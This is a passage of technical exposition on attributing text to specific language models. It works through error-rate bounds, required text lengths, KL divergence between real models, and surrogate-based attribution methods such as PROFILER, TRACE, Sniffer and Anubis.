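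### From an error rate to a number of tokens

The simplest case is the false negative rate of the one-model test, which attributes a text to the suspected model if its log-perplexity is within a tolerance $t$ of the model's average entropy. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the rate is at most

$$2\exp\left[-\frac{Nt}{c\ln K}\min\left(1,\frac{t}{c\ln K}\right)\right], \qquad c=\frac{4\sqrt2}{\ln 2}\approx 8.16$$

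Any realistic tolerance is far smaller than $c\ln K$, so the exponent is $-N(t/(c\ln K))^2$. Setting the bound equal to a tolerated rate $\alpha$ gives

$$N=\left(\frac{c\ln K}{t}\right)^2\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 nats, the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens (about the size of Llama 3's), and the investigator accepts a false negative rate of 1%. Then $c\ln K$ is about 96 and $N$ is about 195,000 tokens.

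The correct figure is probably twice that, about 390,000 tokens, because the theorem behind this bound has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator of the exponent. Radvand and colleagues write in the proof that they absorb the factor into $c$, but the value they give for $c$ does not include it.

The tolerance affects the required length most, since halving it quadruples the length. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only 43% to the length, and increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens adds 29%.

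False positives require much more text. In the candidate comparison, let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of prohibited models, $\epsilon_1$ the minimum KL divergence per token between a prohibited and an approved model, and $\epsilon$ the smallest nonzero probability that any model assigns. For realistic values, the false positive rate is at most

$$2|\mathcal{A}|\exp\left[-N\left(\frac{\epsilon_1/2}{c\ln(1/\epsilon)}\right)^2\right]+2\exp\left[-N\left(\frac{\epsilon_1/2}{c\ln K}\right)^2\right]$$

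The first term covers the chance that a prohibited model gives the text an unusually low score, and the second covers the chance that the true generator gives its own text an unusually high one. For false negatives, the number of approved models replaces $|\mathcal{A}|$.

The first term adds the most to the required text length. In single-precision arithmetic, the smallest ordinary positive number is about $10^{-38}$, so $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is about 87, while $\ln K$ is about 12. Even if the two models differ by one nat per token, a 1% guarantee takes about 11 million tokens, because the proof must cover a generator that keeps choosing tokens to which the other model assigns almost zero probability. Each such token could add 87 nats to the score.

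### Shorter guarantees from capped scores

Radvand and colleagues need far less text because they cap each token's score, which they call clipping. They treat any probability below a chosen level $\tau$ as if it were $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.001$, no token can score more than $L = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. Capping alone would lower the expected score of the model's own text, so they add a correction at each position that restores the expected score to the entropy. The correction depends only on the evaluator's distribution, so it adds no randomness once the earlier tokens are fixed.

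Let $d$ be the minimum separation, meaning the amount by which a wrong candidate's expected capped score exceeds the true generator's. The false positive rate of the candidate comparison is then at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\exp\left(-\frac{Nd^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

With one prohibited model, one approved model and a separation of one nat, 440 tokens are enough to keep each error rate below 1%. For the one-model test, 506 tokens are enough at the same separation and a tolerance of 0.5 nats. Without the cap, the same tolerance led to a figure of 195,000 tokens.

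The required length grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Ten prohibited models raise it from 440 tokens to 660, and a hundred raise it to about 880. Reducing the separation has a much larger effect, because the length grows with the inverse square of the separation. At 0.1 nats, the 440 tokens become about 44,000.

This separation is a difference between capped scores, not the KL divergence. A token with a probability of one in a million scores 6.9 nats instead of 13.8, so capping can discard some of the evidence. Radvand and colleagues give a condition under which a given KL divergence guarantees a given capped separation. But with $\tau = 0.001$ and a vocabulary of 128,000, no pair of models can meet it, because raising every rare token's probability to 0.001 would bring the total to over 100 instead of 1. With $\tau = 10^{-7}$ the condition can hold, and a divergence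 of one nat between the capped distributions then guarantees 1% error rates at about 9,600 tokens. An investigator relying on the 440 figure has to measure the separation in capped scores.

### The shortest text that could be enough

Radvand and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose two models draw tokens independently from fixed distributions with a KL divergence of $D$ nats. Then for any test, however clever, the false positive and false negative rates satisfy

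$$\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}\;\ge\;\tfrac12 e^{-ND}$$

If the divergence is 0.1 nats and the two error rates may total at most 2%, the text must have at least about 32 tokens. The capped-score guarantee requires 44,000 tokens for the same case, so the two proven bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

A rough calculation suggests the answer is near the lower end. After $N$ tokens, the true generator's log-likelihood exceeds the other model's by $ND$ nats on average. For two similar models, the variance of this difference is about $2ND$. The wrong model has the higher likelihood 1% of the time when the average difference is 2.33 standard deviations, which happens when $ND$ is about 10.8 nats. At 0.1 nats per token, that takes about 110 tokens.

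The capped-score bound gives a much longer length because it allows each token's score to vary over the full 6.9 nats, however similar the models are. But similar models give most tokens similar scores, so the noise in the comparison shrinks along with the separation. The required length therefore grows roughly with the inverse of the divergence, rather than its inverse square. This estimate has no guarantee, and it will be poor where a few rare tokens account for most of the difference between the models.

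### How far apart real models are

The relation between variance and divergence also lets researchers measure the distance between real models. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, under many open models. They estimated the divergence between two models as half the variance of the difference in their log-likelihoods. Several of the comparisons use Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

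They report bits per byte of text. The table converts these to nats per token by assuming four bytes per token, which is typical of English, and applies the three calculations above. The last column also assumes that capping does not change the separation.

| Pair of models | Bits per byte | Nats per token | Tokens: lower bound | Tokens: rough estimate | Tokens: capped-score guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
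| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.03 | 106 | 350 | 470,000 |
| Pythia 410M trained from two random seeds | 0.12 | 0.33 | 10 | 33 | 4,000 |
| Neighboring sizes of Pythia | 0.15–0.28 | 0.4–0.8 | 4–8 | 14–26 | 730–2,500 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | 360 |

All the divergences are medians except those for neighboring sizes, which are the range over four pairs.

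These figures seem too high. If they held for generated text, a sentence or two would separate most pairs of models, but the candidate comparison described earlier missed 10% to 14% of Llama 3's texts at 300 tokens. Kishino and colleagues' results also suggest an overestimate. Their median for two randomly chosen models is 2.2 bits per byte, about three times the estimated entropy of the passages. Their median between a model and a copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits is 0.44, more than three times the figure for Pythia retrained from a different seed.

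One likely reason is that the passages come from a training corpus, whereas attribution depends on how models differ on their own output, where they may agree more. Another is that the variance includes differences between documents, for example if one model handles computer code better than the other. The order of the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the lengths. An investigator comparing two particular models would do better to generate text with each and measure the divergence on that text.

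If the two candidate models share a vocabulary, an analyst can also compute the divergence between them at every position of the disputed text. A stretch of boilerplate or a famous quotation may contribute almost nothing, because both models give every word a probability near 1. If half of a text is like that, its average separation is halved, so the capped-score guarantee requires a text four times as long and the rough estimate requires one twice as long.

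### The lengths at which tests levelled off

Radvand and colleagues tested the one-sided version of the one-model test at nine text lengths from 10 to 150 tokens, not counting the human-written prompt. They used the same models, collections of text and 1% limit on false positives as in their main detection experiment.

In most cases, the detection rate came within two percentage points of its 150-token value between 30 and 150 tokens. News and stories typically needed 20 to 30 tokens, and the Wikipedia passages 50 to 100. Radvand and colleagues had expected stories by Erebus, the model trained on fiction, to be hard to tell from human ones, but short passages were enough. The test needed longer passages for Erebus's factual text.

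The upper end of the 30-to-150-token range means little, because each detection rate is compared with its own value at 150 tokens and must match it by that point. A detection rate can also level off without the test being accurate. In the main experiment, the test caught only 72% of Qwen's Wikipedia texts at 300 tokens.

In the length experiment, too, the other source was always human. Radvand and colleagues give one nat per token as a typical gap between human and machine text under a fixed evaluator. At that gap, the proved length of 506 tokens is not wildly above the observed range. Two models from one family may be much closer. No experiment here varies text length while comparing sibling models, so the 30-to-150 range should not be used as a minimum for telling Llama 2 from Llama 3. If a single text is too short, pooling several from the same source may help.

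### When nobody can check the separation

In the one-model test, the alternative source is unknown, so the investigator has to choose the minimum separation $\epsilon_2$ without measuring it. Radvand and colleagues compare this to an indifference zone in statistics, a range of cases too close to distinguish reliably, which a test's guarantee excludes. If the investigator chooses one nat, the guarantee covers any source whose text scores at least one nat away from the suspected model's entropy, but not closer sources. It includes no estimate of how likely those closer sources are.

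Radvand and colleagues suggest choosing a conservative value and compensating with a longer text. This works only if the tolerance shrinks as well. Suppose the investigator keeps a tolerance of 0.5 nats and uses 506 tokens, but the text came from a sibling model whose expected capped score is only 0.2 nats above the suspect's entropy. By the same capped-score inequality, the test attributes the sibling's text to the suspect at least 70% of the time. At 5,000 tokens it does so almost every time, because the score varies less around its expected value, which is well within the tolerance.

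A report that the false positive rate is below 1% is therefore incomplete without the separation it assumes.

### Unboundedly many candidates

Cebrian and Telle argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that text length is not the only obstacle to attribution. They treat a model as the set of all strings it can produce. An investigator sees a stream of the model's outputs, in which every string it can produce eventually appears, and guesses after each output which model is producing them. Attribution succeeds if the investigator eventually names the right model and never changes the answer afterward. The computer scientist E. M. Gold introduced this standard, called identification in the limit, in 1967.

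Cebrian and Telle's simplest example has an alphabet with one letter, x. One model can produce strings of any length, and for every number $k$ there is another model that can produce only strings of up to $k$ letters. If the longest string so far has 50 letters, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the model with a limit of 50. More data can raise the lowest possible limit but can't rule out every limited model. Cebrian and Telle argue that fine-tuning could create the same situation. They assume that for any finite set of a base model's outputs, someone could fine-tune the model to keep producing all of them while losing the ability to produce some others. No finite sample would then be enough to identify the base model.

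The proof is valid, but its assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of the candidate comparison. It requires infinitely many candidates and does not use the probability of each string. It also requires fine-tuning to make some strings impossible, but softmax gives every token a positive probability unless a setting such as top_p removes the token.

In an expanded version, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) claim that even two probabilistic models can be impossible to tell apart. Both models in their example can produce every string of x's, but with different probabilities. The proof lets an adversary choose the order of the strings, for instance from shortest to longest, which hides the frequencies. They acknowledge that samples drawn at the model's own rates could eventually reveal the difference. In their example, strings of even length make up half of one model's output and a sixth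 of the other's, so counting them in about 40 random draws would bring both error rates down to about 1%.

The argument does not apply to a short list of candidates with known probabilities, because the list is finite, the score uses the probabilities, the text is an ordinary draw from the generator, and the investigator accepts a small error rate instead of demanding eventual certainty. Someone who picks unrepresentative outputs from many attempts would weaken the assumption that the text is an ordinary draw.

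The large number of candidate models is less of an obstacle than it seems. Cebrian and colleagues count more than 30,000 possible model variants by 2025, allowing each open model one round of fine-tuning on one known dataset. If every prohibited variant differed from every approved model by one nat in capped scores, about 1,400 tokens would keep false positives below 1%. Computing the scores is also feasible. Cebrian and Telle estimate that scoring a 100,000-token text under all 271 models of known size in their data would take about 8 minutes on the Frontier supercomputer. Scoring it under a short list of models would take a tiny fraction of that time.

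Attribution is hardest between variants of one model, which differ by less than a nat per token. An unlimited set of candidates can include models arbitrarily close to the suspected one, and the minimum text length grows without limit as the divergence approaches zero. At 0.001 nats per token, the lower bound is about 3,200 tokens. Attributing a text to one exact model therefore requires other evidence to rule out its near-copies, such as knowing which models the writer could use.

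## Attribution when the candidate model is closed

Both tests need the suspected model's next-token probabilities, which most leading commercial models no longer return. An investigator can estimate these probabilities by drawing many samples from the suspected model, or can score the text with an open model in its place and compare the scores with those of texts whose source is known.

### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

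With sampling access, the investigator has the model generate the next token $m$ times at each position $n$. The share of draws in which a token comes up is its estimated probability, $\hat p_n(y)$, and the one-model test uses these estimates in place of the exact probabilities:

$$\hat\ell=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\hat p_n(y_n),\qquad \hat h=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_y\hat p_n(y)\ln\hat p_n(y)$$

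At $m$ draws per token, a 300-token text takes $300m$ draws, which is 3,000 at $m=10$, 30,000 at $m=100$ and 300,000 at $m=1{,}000$. The input costs more than the output because every draw needs the text up to that point, about 150 tokens on average. At $m=1{,}000$, the input is about 45 million tokens. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the September 2025 price of GPT-4.1 as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At that price, testing one suspected model would cost about $92 for one text and about $9,200 for a class of 100 essays. An interface that returned many draws per request could be much cheaper.

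The method also requires an interface that lets the investigator write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. Models that reason before they answer pose a further problem, because their next-token distribution depends on reasoning that the investigator usually can't see.

Rare tokens are hard to score from samples, even with a suitable interface. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. Its estimated probability is then zero and its score infinite, which would wrongly rule the model out. The investigator therefore needs to set a minimum probability for such tokens. The capped scores described earlier have the same effect, and 1,000 draws can't measure a score above $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats anyway.

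Sampling also biases both numbers that the test compares. The estimated entropy tends to be too low, because a limited number of draws makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. The estimated log-perplexity tends to be too high, because underestimating a probability raises the score by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If $k$ tokens are plausible at a position and each comes up several times, each error is about $(k-1)/2m$ nats on the model's own text. The errors add up:

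$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell-\hat h]\approx\frac{k-1}{m}$$

With 20 plausible tokens per position, the model's own text would seem to score 0.19 nats above its benchmark at $m=100$ and 0.02 nats above at $m=1{,}000$. A threshold set using sampled scores can correct for some of this bias, but not all of it, because the number of plausible tokens varies from text to text.

Radvand and colleagues prove that enough samples give guarantees similar to those for exact probabilities. They used open models to see how many samples the test needs in practice, because they could compare the sampled results with exact ones. The table shows the share of each model's texts that the test detected with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

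| Collection | Model | $m=10$ | $m=100$ | $m=1{,}000$ | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | Llama 3 8B | 78% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| XSum (news) | Erebus 20B | 3% | 37% | 71% | 83% |
| XSum (news) | Qwen 32B | 95% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 50% | 87% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | Erebus 20B | 0% | 9% | 47% | 48% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | Qwen 32B | 5% | 12% | 24% | 52% |
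| WritingPrompts (stories) | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | Erebus 20B | 25% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | Qwen 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten draws per position were enough to detect every story by Llama 3 and Qwen. On the Wikipedia passages, 1,000 draws detected only 24% of Qwen's texts and 50% of Llama 3's, compared with 52% and 87% using exact probabilities. Human and machine scores are close on factual prose, so estimation errors can hide the difference, and Radvand and colleagues recommend more samples for such texts.

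A common summary of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), makes these losses look smaller. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text by the model gets a score pointing more strongly to the model than a randomly chosen text from another source does. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3 on the Wikipedia passages, 1,000 draws lower the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.93, but they lower the share of texts detected at the strict threshold from 87% to 50%.

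As in the white-box experiments, the other source was always human text, never another model.

### Scoring the text with a third model

A surrogate evaluator can score a text in one pass, but the surrogate's own entropy is no longer the right benchmark. If the closed model has distribution $q$ and the surrogate has distribution $s$, the expected score of the closed model's texts is the cross-entropy $H(q,s)$. The investigator can't calculate this without knowing $q$, but anyone who can use the closed model can score a sample of its texts with the surrogate to see what scores are typical.

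Two generators can have the same average score under one surrogate and different average scores under another. In a language with three tokens, a, b and c, suppose the first generator's probabilities are $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the second's are $(0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$. A surrogate with probabilities $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ gives b and c the same score, so both generators average 1.04 nats per token and their scores can't distinguish them, however long the text. Under a surrogate with probabilities $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, the generators average 0.97 and 1.45 nats per token and are easy to tell apart.

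A surrogate's average score can separate human from machine text fairly well. Radvand and colleagues used a Falcon model with about one billion parameters to score RAID, a public collection of human and machine texts. They compared each text's log-perplexity with the Falcon model's entropy. At a false positive rate of 5%, this detected 82.5% of the unedited texts from 11 other models, several of them closed. The approach relies on language models resembling one another. That resemblance makes it harder to tell which model wrote a text, so attribution methods use more information from the surrogate than an average score.

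### Several surrogates, or the sequence of scores

Using several surrogates can provide more information. Sniffer, the 2023 tool described earlier, uses four. LLMDet, from the same year, covers ten small models. According to Radvand and colleagues, it approximates each model's perplexity from short sequences of tokens sampled from that model, so the user doesn't have to run the models on the text. This takes little compute but is imprecise. LLMDet detected only 35% of RAID's unedited machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 5%, the lowest share of the twelve existing detectors compared.

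SeqXGPT, also from 2023, keeps the scores in order. Two texts can have the same average score even if surprising words are clustered in one and evenly spread in the other, and the sequence preserves this difference. SeqXGPT passes the sequence to a neural network trained on texts from known sources. The network's convolutional layers detect patterns over short runs of tokens, and its self-attention layers relate tokens that are further apart.

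### PROFILER: looking at neighboring tokens

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PROFILER*, argue that different models' next-token scores are too similar to be enough on their own, so their method also uses the surrogate's probabilities for neighboring tokens.

One example in the PROFILER paper contains the words "perception of the object". After processing "perception of", the surrogate model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An ordinary score uses only the probability of "the", the actual next token. PROFILER also uses the probability of "of", which would repeat the previous word, and of "object", which would skip a word.

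In the standard setting, PROFILER looks at six tokens at each position, namely the last three that the surrogate has processed and the next three. If $s_t$ is the surrogate's distribution after the first $t$ tokens of a text $x$, the six losses are

$$L_j(t)=-\ln s_t(x_{t+j}),\qquad j=-2,-1,0,1,2,3$$

The loss for $j=1$ is the ordinary next-token score. Across the text, the losses form six series. For each series, PROFILER computes the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and median, and the same five statistics for its changes from token to token. It also measures how much each pair of series differs, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. This gives 75 numbers per surrogate. PROFILER trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the source from these numbers.

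Guo and colleagues tested PROFILER on texts by people and five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models were old by the end of 2026. For each of the six sources, the classifier had to separate that source's texts from those of the other five. The training and test texts came from the same collection. The table shows the AUC averaged over all six.

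| Collection | Typical length | Sniffer | SeqXGPT | PROFILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | About 790 characters | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Yelp reviews | Under 500 characters | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Creative writing | Over 2,850 characters | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Student essays | Over 2,850 characters | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Short Python programs | Under 50 lines | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
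| Long C++ programs | Over 100 lines | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

PROFILER has the highest average in every row, with its largest leads on short texts and code. But the averages include human writing, which is the easiest source to recognize. On the abstracts, PROFILER's AUC is above 0.99 for human texts. It is 0.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.94 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Gemini, 0.88 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.80 for Claude 3 Sonnet. An AUC of 0.80 means that, one time in five, a random abstract from another source looks more like Sonnet's work than a random abstract by Sonnet does.

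Guo and colleagues also trained the classifier on the original texts and tested it on versions that each model had reworded. The average AUC on the essays fell from 0.97 to 0.82. On the reworded Yelp reviews, PROFILER detected just over half of each source's texts on average, at a false positive rate of about 10%. That accuracy could help an investigator choose which leads to follow, but it is far too low to justify accusing someone on the basis of one review.

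In a later test on abstracts, Guo and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B as sources, and PROFILER's AUC for each was above 0.99. When they instead added newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the AUC for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.94 to 0.87. New models are easy to recognize if they are unlike the others, but adding a model related to an existing one makes the existing models harder to tell apart.

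### TRACE: mapping the changes from token to token

Shetty and colleagues designed TRACE for long texts such as books. Its two versions, one based on ranks and the other on entropy, record how a surrogate's measurements change from one token to the next and collect these changes in a map called a fingerprint.

The rank version first ranks each token of the text among the surrogate's predictions, where rank 1 is the token to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability. TRACE then pairs each token's rank with the next token's and counts the pairs. There are too many possible ranks to count every combination separately, so TRACE groups the ranks into bins, which are narrow for the common low ranks and wide for the rare high ranks.

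A toy version with two bins shows how this works. Suppose GPT-2 gives the nine words of a short sentence these invented ranks, and that ranks 1 to 3 count as low:

| Token | The | old | clock | stopped | at | noon | and | nobody | noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Bin | low | high | high | high | low | high | low | high | low |

Nine tokens make eight adjacent pairs. Three go from low to high, three from high to low and two from high to high. Dividing these counts by eight gives the text's fingerprint, which the next table compares with invented fingerprints for two models.

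| Pair | Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| low, high | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| high, low | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| high, high | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Model A tends to alternate between predictable and surprising words, while model B produces runs of each. The order of the token ranks therefore distinguishes the models, but counting low ranks would not, because half of each model's tokens have low ranks.

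TRACE compares fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two fingerprints $f$ and $g$, it first takes their average, $\bar f=(f+g)/2$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{JS}(f,g)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(f\,\|\,\bar f)+\tfrac12 D(g\,\|\,\bar f)}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for fingerprints with no pairs in common. Comparing each fingerprint with the average keeps the result finite even if one of them has an empty cell, as the text does for low, low. In the example, the text is 0.27 from model A and 0.58 from model B, so TRACE would attribute it to model A.

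The real method uses 50 bins and stores a separate fingerprint for each book in the reference collection. It attributes a new text to the model that wrote the closest book, or names no model if that book is not similar enough. A map with 50 bins on each side has 2,500 cells, so a text of 10,000 tokens gives only about four pairs per cell. Shetty and colleagues found that the rank version's results levelled off at about 50,000 tokens per book.

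The entropy version replaces the rank with the surrogate's entropy after each token, which measures how many continuations seemed plausible. It does not use the probability of the actual next token. Each pair of successive entropies is a point on a plane, and TRACE smooths the points into a density map on a 50-by-50 grid. Partly because of the smoothing, this version needs less text than the rank version, and its results levelled off at about 10,000 tokens. Shetty and colleagues note that the GPT models' maps look rounder than the Gemini models', which are closer to square.

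Other recent detectors use similar measurements to tell human from machine text. SurpMark, from *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), uses a more general form of the measure that TRACE uses to compare maps. RelPPR, from *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), uses local changes in entropy. Either method might be adapted to attribution, but both may depend on features that all language models share.

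### Do different models' scores overlap too much?

Guo and colleagues base their objection to next-token scores mainly on Binoculars, the two-model detector. When they plotted its scores, human texts stood apart from those by four commercial models, but the four models' scores largely overlapped. In their main comparison, Binoculars and the other single-score detectors had an average AUC of about 0.50 across the six sources, which looks like guessing.

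However, that average would be about 0.5 for any single score, no matter how good, when each source has about the same number of texts. This is because, for any two sources, the chance that the first scores higher and the chance that the second does add up to 1. For example, if the six sources' scores fell into six separate bands, an investigator could identify the source of every text from its score, but the AUCs would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which still average 0.5.

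For individual sources, Binoculars has an AUC on the abstracts of 0.98 for human texts, 0.61 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.21 for Gemini. Nearly all the human texts score above the machine texts, which lowers every model's AUC. Allowing for that, GPT-4 Turbo's abstracts score higher than another model's about 75% of the time, and Gemini's about 26% of the time. If the models did not differ, both figures would be 50%. The scores therefore carry some information about the source, although they overlap heavily, as Guo and colleagues argue.

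Combining next-token scores from several surrogates makes attribution much more accurate. Sniffer uses only these scores, and its average AUC is within 0.06 of PROFILER's on every prose collection except the Yelp reviews. On Gemini's creative writing, Sniffer has an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for PROFILER.

PROFILER's results also cast doubt on the value of a wide context. The average AUC on the abstracts is 0.916 with a window of two tokens, which covers only the last token processed and the next one, and it is the same with a window of six. The wider window doesn't help on the essays either, and it raises the AUC noticeably only on the C++ programs, from 0.85 to 0.88. PROFILER's lead over Sniffer may therefore come from its more detailed statistics, or from the one neighboring token that even the smallest window includes. Running PROFILER on the next-token scores alone would help settle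 which explanation is right, but the smallest window Guo and colleagues report is two tokens.

TRACE provides further evidence, because it uses only the surrogate's next-token predictions. Shetty and colleagues tested it on books by ten models, five with 10 to 35 training books in each random split of the data and five with three to five. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each model, it combines the share of attributions to that model that are correct with the share of the model's texts that the method finds, then averages the results across models. On the models with more training books, a classifier that used only a book's average rank scored 0.27, while TRACE's rank maps scored 0.78. For entropy, the average scored 0.33 and the maps 0.91. Averaging evidently discards much of what distinguishes the models. But a map of pairs also records how common each rank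 is, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from word order.

These results don't refute the objection for short texts. At four characters per token, the abstracts are only about 200 tokens long, while TRACE needs at least 10,000. Shetty and colleagues describe adapting it to shorter texts as an open problem. For a single essay, an investigator would do better to combine several surrogates or use richer statistics, as Sniffer and PROFILER do.

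DeTeCtive may be the best method for short texts, and it doesn't use next-token probabilities. It trains a text encoder to place texts by the same source close together. Its average AUC was 0.94 on the abstracts, slightly above PROFILER's 0.92, but 0.70 on the Python programs, below PROFILER's 0.80.

### Choosing the surrogate

A surrogate only has to respond differently to texts from different generators. It doesn't have to be as strong as the suspected model or closely related to it. Shetty and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on books by models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

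They repeated the experiment with two newer surrogates of about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 from the research institute Ai2 and Gemma 3 from Google. The table shows macro-F1 scores for models and genres that were in the training data. The last two rows use the norm-mean measure instead of the Jensen–Shannon distance. This measure treats the maps as landscapes and compares the directions of their slopes.

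| Version of TRACE | Training books per model | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, Jensen–Shannon | 10–35 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Rank, Jensen–Shannon | 3–5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Entropy, Jensen–Shannon | 10–35 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Entropy, Jensen–Shannon | 3–5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Entropy, norm-mean | 10–35 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Entropy, norm-mean | 3–5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

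Shetty and colleagues conclude that TRACE is robust to the choice of surrogate. This seems right when there are plenty of training books, because the scores in each row differ by less than 0.1. The differences are larger with three to five books per model, and Gemma 3 scores only half as high as GPT-2 in the last row. Some of this is probably chance, since each score averages only three random splits of the data and the results varied considerably between splits.

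Guo and colleagues compared six surrogates for PROFILER, all from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On the abstracts, the average AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 for single surrogates and was 0.92 for all six together. Size made little difference, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The choice of surrogate mattered more for Python, where Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 and the other five ranged from 0.73 to 0.79. An investigator should therefore test several surrogates on texts of known source that are of the same kind as the disputed one.

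Running a surrogate takes little time. PROFILER averaged 0.44 seconds per abstract and Sniffer 0.12 seconds. Most of the work is collecting the reference texts, which the investigator has to score with the same surrogate as the disputed text. A provider can change a closed model without changing its name, so references collected after an update may not match a text written before it.

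## Testing many texts at once and telling related models apart

An investigator sometimes has many texts that probably share a source, such as all the posts from one social media account or all the code a contractor delivered. Pooling them helps because their log-likelihoods can be added. Twenty 30-token posts provide about as much evidence for comparing candidate models as one 600-token text, which may be enough to distinguish models that are too similar to tell apart from a single post.

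This works only if the texts really do share a source. Suppose a share $f$ of the tokens comes from model A and the rest from model B, and the KL divergence between the models is $D$ in both directions. Model A's expected lead per token is then

$$fD-(1-f)D=(2f-1)D$$

If A wrote three quarters of the tokens, the lead is half what it would be if A had written all of them, and the investigator needs about four times as much text to reach the same error rate. If A wrote only half of the tokens, the expected lead is zero.

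### Anubis: testing a whole collection

Canonne and colleagues designed Anubis to attribute code in mixed collections. The investigator names a suspected model and sets two thresholds, such as 90% and 30%. Anubis decides whether at least 90% of the samples came from that model or at most 30% did. It isn't meant to classify collections that fall in between.

The approach comes from distribution testing, a branch of statistics for testing whether samples came from a given distribution or from one far from it. It would be impractical to generate programs with the suspected model and check whether the same programs appear equally often in both collections. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different sequences of 100 tokens, so two collections from the same model may have few or no programs in common. With samples alone, the number required grows almost in proportion to the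 number of possible sequences.

Probability estimates make the problem manageable, because an investigator can compare two different programs by how probable the model finds each one. Anubis works as follows:

1. Generate a fresh collection with the suspected model, as large as the one under investigation.
2. Estimate the model's probability for every sample in both collections, using EVAL+, the algorithm described earlier that allows for alternative tokenizations.
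3. Sort the samples into buckets by probability. One bucket covers probabilities from 1/2 to 1, the next from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on.
4. Compare how the two collections are spread over the buckets, and reject the suspected model if they differ too much.
5. Within each bucket, check whether the same strings occur equally often in both collections, and reject the model if they don't.

The fourth step is feasible with a modest number of samples because even $10^{470}$ possible sequences need only about 1,560 buckets. The fifth step addresses the weakness of the one-model test. In the earlier three-token example, b and c would fall into the same bucket, but counting each one separately would show that the other generator never uses c.

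The counting works only if strings repeat. For a string that occurs $z_1$ times in one collection and $z_2$ times in the other, Anubis adds

$$\frac{(z_1-z_2)^2-z_1-z_2}{z_1+z_2}$$

to its total, which is zero for any string that occurs only once. Short programs often repeat, but essays practically never do. On essays, Anubis would in effect compare only the distributions of scores and would keep the one-model test's weakness.

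Canonne and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the test. The guarantee requires the number of samples to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible strings, and it assumes that the suspected model's distribution is close to uniform. Neither condition is realistic for a language model, so the evidence for Anubis comes from its experiments.

Canonne and colleagues used three models to generate 2,000 solutions each to 164 Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The suspected models were DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and CodeGemma (2 billion), and the alternative source was always Stable-Code (3 billion). They mixed the solutions in different proportions. Anubis achieved an AUC above 0.9 when distinguishing between collections with at least 90% of their code from the suspected model and collections with at most 30%. The AUC fell as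 these thresholds moved closer together. They also report at least 80% reliability with 1,000 samples.

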